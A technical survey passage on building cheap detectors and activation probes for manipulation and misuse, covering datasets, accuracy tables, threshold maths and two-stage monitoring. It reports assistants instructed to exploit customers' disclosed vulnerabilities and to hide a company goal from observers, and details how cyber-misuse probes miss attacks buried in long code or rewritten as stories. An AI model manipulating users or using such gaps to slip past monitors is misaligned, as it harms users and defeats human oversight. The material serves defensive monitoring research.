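Prompted models have improved only modestly on the consensus subset. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.9% to 77.8% by giving it examples with step-by-step reasoning written by people. Asking the model to reason without such examples made it slightly less accurate. The model treated conflict and fragmented or informal speech as signs of manipulation.

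Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, tested newer models on three datasets: MentalManip, LegalCon (1,038 courtroom exchanges), and their own ReaMent (5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos). They kept only the ReaMent dialogues on which all annotators agreed. Their training method, MentalMAD, uses a larger model to write additional dialogues and explanations, then trains a small model, first on several tasks and then on the yes-or-no judgement alone. The table gives accuracy.

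| Detector | MentalManip | ReaMent | LegalCon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag everything | 69.1% | 70.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat, prompted | 72.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 74.6% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ordinary fine-tuning | 74.1% | 74.5% | 59.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MentalMAD | 76.8% | 81.2% | 86.1% |

Gao and colleagues' best small model reached 78.6% on MentalManip, two points above RoBERTa-base's 2024 result. With 583 test dialogues, the standard error is nearly two points, so the two models are hard to tell apart. The prompted models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. MentalMAD's larger gains on the other datasets suggest that training data and method matter a great deal. But Gao and colleagues trained a separate detector for each dataset, so their results don't show whether a detector trained on films works on real conversations or in court.

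GPT-5 Chat flagged about 80% of the non-manipulative film dialogues and 84% of the harmless web dialogues. In the courtroom dataset, it flagged only about 5% of the harmless exchanges but missed more than half of the manipulative ones. Because these errors are in opposite directions, no single change to its threshold would correct them in all three datasets.

### Naming the technique

Identifying which manipulation technique someone is using is harder than detecting manipulation. On MentalManip, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base had a macro-F1 of 0.334 for techniques, less than half its score for detection. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. GPT-4o named the techniques with 27% accuracy, or 42% when it first had to list how each person behaved.

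Research on persuasion and propaganda in news has produced similar scores. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.237 for a classifier of 23 persuasion techniques in nine languages, three of which were absent from its training data. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites several 2024 studies in which prompted language models did significantly worse than trained transformer classifiers at detecting propaganda techniques. That gap may have changed with newer models.

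Some techniques are much easier to recognise from their wording than others. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), a classifier based on character sequences had an F1 of 0.56 for name-calling in Bulgarian but 0.26 for questioning someone's reputation, even though the second technique had more examples. Insults tend to use particular words, while someone can question a reputation in almost any words. Guilt by association, which was also rare, scored zero in all three reported languages. Manipulation by guilt is probably also hard to recognise from its wording, because a phrase like "you would stay" contains no unusual words.

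The experiment closest to a lightweight detector is in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), which trained linear probes on vectors from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model with only about 100 examples per class. GPT-4o generated the training dialogues, and one test used conversations in which people asked others to donate to charity. The probe for successful persuasion worked best around the middle of these conversations, when people usually said whether they would donate. In one failed persuasion attempt, its score dropped at the refusal but rose again at "Have a nice day!", so the score partly reflected friendliness rather than agreement.

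Most of the original conversations in the charity test were persuasive, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write additional unpersuasive ones. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy by recognising machine-written text rather than persuasion. The probe also detects whether persuasion worked, not whether the persuader used manipulation. Jaipersaud and colleagues propose extending the method to manipulation but did not test it.

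A detector trained on manipulation by people may also miss manipulation by AI models, and vice versa. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that people rely more on emotion, social pressure and the example of others, while language models mostly use logic and evidence. A detector trained on emotional pleas between people could miss a chatbot that manipulates with selective facts.

### Detecting manipulative assistants

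Jiang and colleagues' customer service data allow a better comparison of detectors because every detector is tested on the same conversations. Their hardest task was to separate exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. They trained on 5,252 replies, and no scenario appeared in both training and testing. The table shows AUC, averaged over five families of language models.

| Detector | Reply only | Customer's message and reply |
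|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted word counts | 0.696 | 0.678 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.862 | 0.887 |
| DeBERTaV3-base, fine-tuned | 0.867 | 0.906 |

Both encoders learned more than vocabulary. Adding the customer's message to the input improved them but not the word-count classifier, which can't represent how a reply uses what the customer said. Paraphrasing the replies and banning the most predictive phrases, such as "given your", reduced AUC by only 0.032. The best prompted judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, averaged 0.666 and 0.643 on an easier selection of replies from assistants with openly stated goals.

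DeBERTaV3-base did slightly better than the larger RoBERTa-large, which fits the idea that training on replaced tokens helps with small differences in wording. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining data. Jiang and colleagues did not test an NLI-trained model or a probe on frozen sentence embeddings, so the five objectives can't be ranked from these results.

Two further tests resemble pairs B and C. The encoders missed more exploitative replies when the customer had disclosed a real vulnerability than when the customer had stated the opposite (15–29% versus 8–16% for DeBERTaV3 on open models). Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting a distressed customer and exploiting the distress take many of the same words, which is the difficulty in pair B.

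For the other test, they trained on three kinds of disclosure and tested on a fourth. AUC was 0.730, compared with 0.840 for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four. The assistants used different tactics for each disclosure, such as offering anxious customers relief and telling customers short of money that the purchase was really a saving. As in pair C, similar conduct was expressed in different words. When they instead left one of 12 domains, such as travel or health, out of training and tested on it, AUC fell only from 0.886 to 0.884.

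DeBERTaV3 performed much worse with few labels. With 824 training replies, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.66, below that of the word-count classifier trained on the full set. But three passes over 824 replies in batches of 16 take only about 155 steps, and Mosbach and colleagues showed that runs this short can fail for lack of training. A longer run might have done better, so this result doesn't reliably establish the minimum number of labels needed.

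The conduct was also easier to detect than the intent behind it. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether a sales push came from a hidden company goal. AUC was 0.949 when the company had stated the goal to the assistant, but 0.612 when it had also told the assistant to hide the goal. Two people who judged a sample of these concealed-goal replies were 56% and 66% accurate, little better than chance. A detector trained on such replies reached 0.955, so they did contain a clue, possibly the neutral style the instructions asked for, which another company could avoid.

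### Evidence borrowed from misuse

Several findings in earlier sections come only from experiments on misuse and other unsafe text. They include the advantage of chat models over base models, the benefit of a matching hypothesis in skill screening, and the retrieval results. None of these experiments tested manipulation between people, so applying their rankings to it is a guess.

That guess is least certain for chat models, because their advantage may depend on refusal training. Findings about memorization and shifting thresholds should carry over more reliably, since they don't depend on what the labels mean.

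### Missing distinctions or disputed labels

Transfer could be weak because the representations don't distinguish manipulation from other talk, or because people disagree about which conversations are manipulative. Wang and colleagues support the first explanation with a plot of sentence embeddings from a small MiniLM encoder, in which manipulative and other dialogues overlap. They conclude that conventional embeddings alone are insufficient. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a probe would find.

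*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) shows that embeddings can encode sentiment even when it barely affects the distances between them. Across eleven frozen embedding models, linear probes identified the sentiment of film reviews with 77% to 91% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity of two reviews with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than that of two with opposite sentiments. In a related MiniLM model, the direction between positive and negative reviews accounted for just 2.4% of the variance, so it hardly shows in a plot, although a probe can still use it.

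Some distinctions may be missing from the representations. On one 2026 embedding model, Naser Moghadasi's probe for offensive tweets was only 0.3 points more accurate than always choosing the most common class, and the probe for hate speech was 1.6 points less accurate. When one class is much more common, a probe can rank examples usefully without beating that baseline, and the study doesn't report AUC, which would measure the ranking. Jiang and colleagues' results show that encoders can learn to detect one kind of manipulation from thousands of labels. They don't show whether the encoders represented the distinction before fine-tuning, which matters most for a probe trained on a few hundred labels.

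Annotators agreed less on labels for ReaMent (kappa 0.52) and the *Survivor* conversations (0.429) than for MentalManip (0.596). Khanna and colleagues' annotators found accusation, denial and feigned innocence especially hard to label. A transcript often doesn't show whether a speaker who denies something is telling the truth.

Averages can hide such disagreement. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), raters picked a deliberately provoked AI response as more manipulative than the ordinary one in 72% of ratings. Two raters who each chose it 72% of the time at random would agree in 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, of cases, and the actual raters agreed in 59%. They tended to pick the provoked response, but their agreement on particular examples was no better than chance.

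Even so, disputed dialogues account for little of the error on MentalManip. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on all 4,000 dialogues with majority labels, its accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 76.6% on the consensus subset, which excludes every dialogue on which the annotators disagreed.

Differences between definitions probably hurt transfer more. Jiang and colleagues don't count empathy as exploitation, while the instructions for the AI judge in *CogManip* (2026) give "one extra empathetic sentence" as an example of covert manipulation. A detector that learned one rule perfectly would fail a test based on the other. GPT-5 Chat's reversal between film and courtroom dialogues also fits this explanation, although those conversations differ in many ways besides their labels.

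Asking annotators a narrower question may reduce the problem. Jiang and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the company's option and 0.69 on whether it exploited the disclosure. Both are higher than the agreement on whether a dialogue contains any manipulation, but the texts and annotators also differed. To separate the effects of inconsistent labeling from those of the representation, researchers could have the same people label film, video and courtroom dialogues under one definition, then train identical probes on each set and test them on the others. If transfer remained weak despite good agreement, the representation would be the more likely cause.

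## Building a cheap detector from a few hundred labels

Several studies compare backbones on the same safety data, but their results don't give a developer with a few hundred labels a reliable general ranking.

### Comparisons on the same data

*Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) compared three encoders as classifiers of harmful prompts and answers, and DeBERTaV3-base did best. Plain BERT missed too many of the finer differences. HateBERT, a version of BERT with further training on toxic online posts, generalized poorly to other kinds of harm, so pretraining on harmful text doesn't always help. DeBERTaV3 was pretrained with replaced-token detection, but it also has a newer architecture and more pretraining data than BERT, so its lead can't be credited to the objective alone.

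*From BERT to Qwen* (2025) compared the encoders DistilBERT and RoBERTa with small Qwen and Gemma decoders on one hate speech dataset, using identical splits. After fine-tuning, the decoders matched or slightly beat the encoders. When two models perform equally well, the one that costs less to run is the better choice for a cheap detector. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a BERT model used for both features and classification clearly beat the other models on known jailbreaks, although part of its lead may come from having learned familiar wording.

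*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) has the closest comparison of small sentence encoders. Its classifiers used embeddings from MPNet, MiniLM or a third small encoder, some with added information about sentiment, emotion, entailment or the user's query. On 402 answers from one Qwen model, eight of these combinations had F1 scores of 0.88 or 0.89, a difference of only a few answers. On 10,000 answers from other models, one of the MiniLM combinations scored 0.67, with a precision of 0.54. A smaller share of harmful answers could explain some of that drop, but changing the test data clearly affected the score more than changing the encoder did.

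### A selection procedure

Since published results don't settle the choice, the developer has to run a small comparison. With frozen backbones this takes little computation.

1. Put near-duplicates in groups, and keep each group on one side of every split.
2. Set aside two whole sources of text. Use one to choose between detectors and the other once, at the end, to measure the winner.
3. Fit a regularized logistic regression to counts of short character sequences, as a text-only baseline.
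4. Compute embeddings with several frozen backbones of similar size, and fit the same kind of classifier to each.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on about ten random samples of the training labels, with the same samples for every backbone.
6. Compare the results on the first unseen source.
7. Fine-tune the best one or two backbones, and keep a fine-tuned version only if it does better on that source.

Near-duplicates include messages from one conversation, rewrites of one template and answers to one question. A simple way to find others is to list the five-word sequences in each text, then divide the number that two texts share by the number that occur in either. If two messages have 20 sequences each and share 15, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The developer links every pair above a limit of perhaps 0.5 and treats linked texts as one group. Random splits can be badly misleading without this step,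 as Akhi's perfect score on one showed.

The text-only baseline sometimes beats a pretrained model. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a linear classifier on character sequences that had an F1 of 0.92 on a test where Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 scored 0.59. Differences in training data may explain much of that gap, because Prompt-Guard-2 was already trained on other examples. Still, if character counts do equally well on an unseen source, a developer has no reason to use a backbone.

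For step 4, a reasonable shortlist is DeBERTaV3-base, an NLI-trained version of the same model, a paraphrase encoder and a retrieval encoder, all available with 100 to 200 million parameters. Chat models are usually larger, so adding one means the test compares compute as well as pretraining objective. Every backbone should get the same pooling rule and the same amount of tuning, including the choice of which layer to use.

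The classifier's training settings can greatly affect its performance. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a collection of small public datasets, using vectors from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma base model. Their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression on the same model's vectors, from an earlier study, reached 0.95. Both classifiers are linear, and Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. A developer comparing backbones could choose the wrong one by making this mistake with only one of them.

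Repeated samples show whether a lead is larger than the noise. Suppose backbone A beats backbone B by an average of 0.02 AUC over ten samples, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the ten differences. The standard error is 0.03/√10, or about 0.01, so the lead is only about twice its standard error. Even this overstates the evidence for A, because the samples overlap and share a test set. When the top backbones are this close, it makes sense to choose the one that takes less compute to run.

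Fine-tuning comes last because it can fail in more ways when labels are few. Testing it fairly means using enough training steps and training the classification head before the rest of the model. The final source stays unused until a detector has been chosen, because picking the best of ten detectors on one test set inflates the winner's score on that set.

### 20, 200 and 2,000 labels

The choice also depends on access to activations, the vectors that a chatbot computes as it processes a message. A company that runs its own chatbot can train a probe on them. A company has to run a separate backbone if it uses someone else's model through an interface that returns only text, or if it checks messages between people. The table lists suggested starting points.

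| Labels | Separate backbone | Activations available |
|---:|---|---|
| 20 | An NLI classifier or a prompted chat model, with a written definition of the harm | A linear probe, after a prompt that asks the model to classify the message |
| 200 | Logistic regression on frozen embeddings, compared with SetFit and an NLI classifier | A strongly regularized linear probe |
| 2,000 | A fine-tuned encoder, if it wins on the unseen source | A probe with learned pooling or several layers |

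Twenty labels are too few to choose a backbone. If ten are harmful and a detector catches eight, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 44% to 97%. The labels are more useful for checking that a written definition gives sensible results. Burnham and colleagues got good results this way with about 25 labelled tweets, though their concept could be defined in one sentence.

With activations, the prompt can include the definition of what to detect. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends prompting the model about the task before probing it, because such probes need fewer labels and generalize well. However, the model then has to process the extra prompt, so the detector can't simply reuse the vectors computed while answering the user. If that takes too much compute, the probe can instead use features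 from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Tillman and Mossing found that, without the extra prompt, these probes beat probes on the raw vectors, but someone first has to train a sparse autoencoder for the model.

A coarse comparison becomes possible at 200 labels. With 50 harmful texts in the test set, a recall of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. By 2,000 labels, fine-tuning is a serious option, and the benefit of NLI training had mostly disappeared at that size in Laurer and colleagues' political tasks. The DeBERTaV3 classifier in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* improved little between about 2,000 and 20,000 labels. The added labels were of the same kind, so labels from a new source might still have helped.

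If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain about two harmful examples to label. OpenAI's LASER method combines logistic classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. A small team can do something similar by training a rough classifier, labelling the messages it scores highest, and retraining it. The test set also needs a random sample, because this search misses the kinds of harm that the classifier scores low.

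### Base rates and the threshold

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and the detector catches 80% of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so more than half of its alarms are false. At 0.1% it would flag about 10. If π is the share of harmful messages, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

which gives 45% in the first case and 89% in the second.

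That calculation holds recall at 80%, but raising the threshold on the same detector makes it miss more harm. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, a detector with 80% recall at 1% false positives has only about 53% recall at 0.1%, so it would raise 53 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Getting 80 correct alarms with only 10 false ones would take a better detector.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless texts. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 300 harmless texts is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This is still 5% when f is 1%, so a perfect result on 300 texts can't rule out a rate near 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

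When harm is known to be rare, a developer can estimate a detector's false positive rate from unlabelled traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1,000. At least 900 of the flagged messages must be harmless, so the false positive rate is between 0.9% and 1%. The method fails when harmful messages are as common as flagged ones, because most of the flagged messages could then be harmful.

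The costs of the errors should determine which rate to aim for. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

loss = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks at 2. With these weights, cutting missed attacks by 10 percentage points justifies at most one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic. A crisis service that screens for coercion might want almost the opposite weights.

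### Probes on the monitored model

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Anthropic reports that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a six-layer network on vectors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The network's F1 on BeaverTails was 82.7%, compared with 84.4% and 86.7% for two 7-billion-parameter guard models. It has 12.6 million parameters and was trained on batches of 1,024 examples, so a project with 200 labels can't simply copy this training setup. A probe also depends on one particular chatbot, whereas a detector with its own backbone keeps working when the chatbot is replaced.

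Google DeepMind's Gemini probes, from January 2026, show that a detector can work on short prompts but fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained these probes to detect cyberattacks using only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. When they hid harmful requests in or around large amounts of computer code, the probe that averaged scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

For example, suppose a detector averages its token scores, and each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1, almost the same as for a harmless prompt of that length. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the harmful prompt would flag the harmless ones too.

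The redesigned probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

v̄ₜ = Σ (j = t − 9 to t) aⱼvⱼ / Σ (j = t − 9 to t) aⱼ

score = max over t of v̄ₜ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is a learned weight. In the example, any window inside the harmful request averages 10, however long the prompt is. The table compares this rule with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to judge the same requests. All the probe thresholds came from short prompts.

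| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

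Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring individual tokens catches every long attack but also flags 44% of harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. The ten-token window avoids most of the missed attacks and most of the false alarms, but it helps little with attacks that another model rewrote as stories. The probe still missed 42% of those.

Training a probe on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it raised the training cost 22-fold. Changing the pooling rule required no new labels and helped much more than searching for a good random seed. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered the weighted error by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The median run of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for plain averaging.

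### A probe trained on a million labels

In November 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* introduced Reflection AI's probe for its language model Beam. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters and monitors sessions in which Beam works as an agent, running commands as well as answering. It compresses each token's vector from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses those 64 numbers to update a running memory of the session, so its score can depend on earlier messages.

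The researchers split each session into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each one. For comparison, they prompted Kimi K3, a large open language model, to judge the text of every chunk. The 5% and 1% settings use thresholds that flag at most those percentages of harmless validation sessions.

| Measure | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
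|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |

The probe's 20-point lead over Kimi K3 on chunks at the 5% setting somewhat overstates its advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. But it still ranked chunks better, scoring 0.884 to Kimi K3's 0.781 on AUC limited to false positive rates up to 10%. The two are nearly tied at catching whole sessions at the 5% setting. The probe is mainly better at finding where the harm occurs, which matters to a system that has to step in before an agent runs a command.

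The labels probably gave the probe an advantage, because a language-model judge labelled the training and test chunks by the same procedure. The probe could learn that judge's rules from examples, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt describing the policy. On isolated requests from a separate benchmark, Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the probe at low false positive rates (0.877 to 0.867, within the margin of error). In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions there with a separate threshold.

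A probe that takes little compute to run can still be expensive to train. The researchers trained this one on 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and each label could take several calls to a language model. At an assumed one cent per label, the labels alone would cost more than $10,000. When they trained on subsets of increasing size, starting at ten chunks, performance was still improving at a million chunks. So the plateau near 2,000 labels in the DeBERTaV3 experiment isn't a general limit. Locating harm in long sessions from several sources is harder than classifying separate prompts and answers.

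Variety mattered at least as much as quantity. A probe trained on about 325,000 chunks from synthetic attacks scored 0.698 on sessions from real use and outside suppliers, by the same restricted AUC. A probe trained on about 316,000 chunks from all the sources scored 0.836, and its score on the synthetic sessions was only 0.007 lower. A team with 300 labels would probably benefit from spreading them over several sources too, though no one has tested this at that scale. The false-positive rate also varied by source. At the 5% setting, the probe trained on all the sources flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions and 6.9% of harmless sessions from real use.

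A team that only needs to flag sessions can save effort by labelling each session once instead of labelling its chunks. In matched experiments, probes trained on session labels ranked sessions slightly better than probes trained on chunk labels (0.958 versus 0.947 in one pair), but they were much worse at finding the harmful requests within a session (0.641 versus 0.900).

Running the probe also slows the system. With 64 users and the probe on one of Beam's four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor, a 25% increase in hardware, reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

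### Two-stage detection

A two-stage system uses a cheap detector on every message and sends only some of them to a more expensive reviewer, usually a prompted language model. If the detector costs c₁ per message, the reviewer costs c₂ and a share q of messages goes to review, then

average cost = c₁ + q · c₂

In the same 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, a first stage tuned to be sensitive might catch 95 of the harmful ones at a false positive rate of 5%, which also passes 495 harmless messages to the reviewer. The reviewer then handles 590 messages instead of 10,000. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, the system raises about 86 correct alarms and 25 false ones, compared with 80 correct and 99 false for the earlier single detector.

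The reviewer's 5% error rate is the weak point in this calculation. The harmless messages that reach the reviewer are the ones that most resemble harmful messages, so its false positive rate will probably be higher on them than on ordinary messages. If that rate were 20%, the system would raise 99 false alarms, as many as the single detector. Developers should therefore measure the reviewer's error rate on messages that the first stage has flagged. The system's recall is also limited, because the five harmful messages that the first stage missed never reach the reviewer.

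Kramár and colleagues used a different rule, with two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the confidence intervals are wide. One version beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving comes partly from skipping review of the highest scores, so the probe's most confident false alarms go uncorrected. Reviewing the highest scores as well may be worthwhile where a false alarm blocks a user.

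Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed detectors that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists more stages for monitoring the company's own AI agents: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

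A prompted reviewer also suits a small team because it needs no training labels, and people can check its decisions to produce new labels for the first stage. Those labels cover only flagged messages, so the team also has to check some that the detector didn't flag. If the team in the example checks a random 300 of the 9,410 unflagged messages and finds nothing harmful, up to about 1% of the 9,410 could still be harmful. That would be about 94 messages, nearly as many as the 100 harmful ones the system was meant to find.
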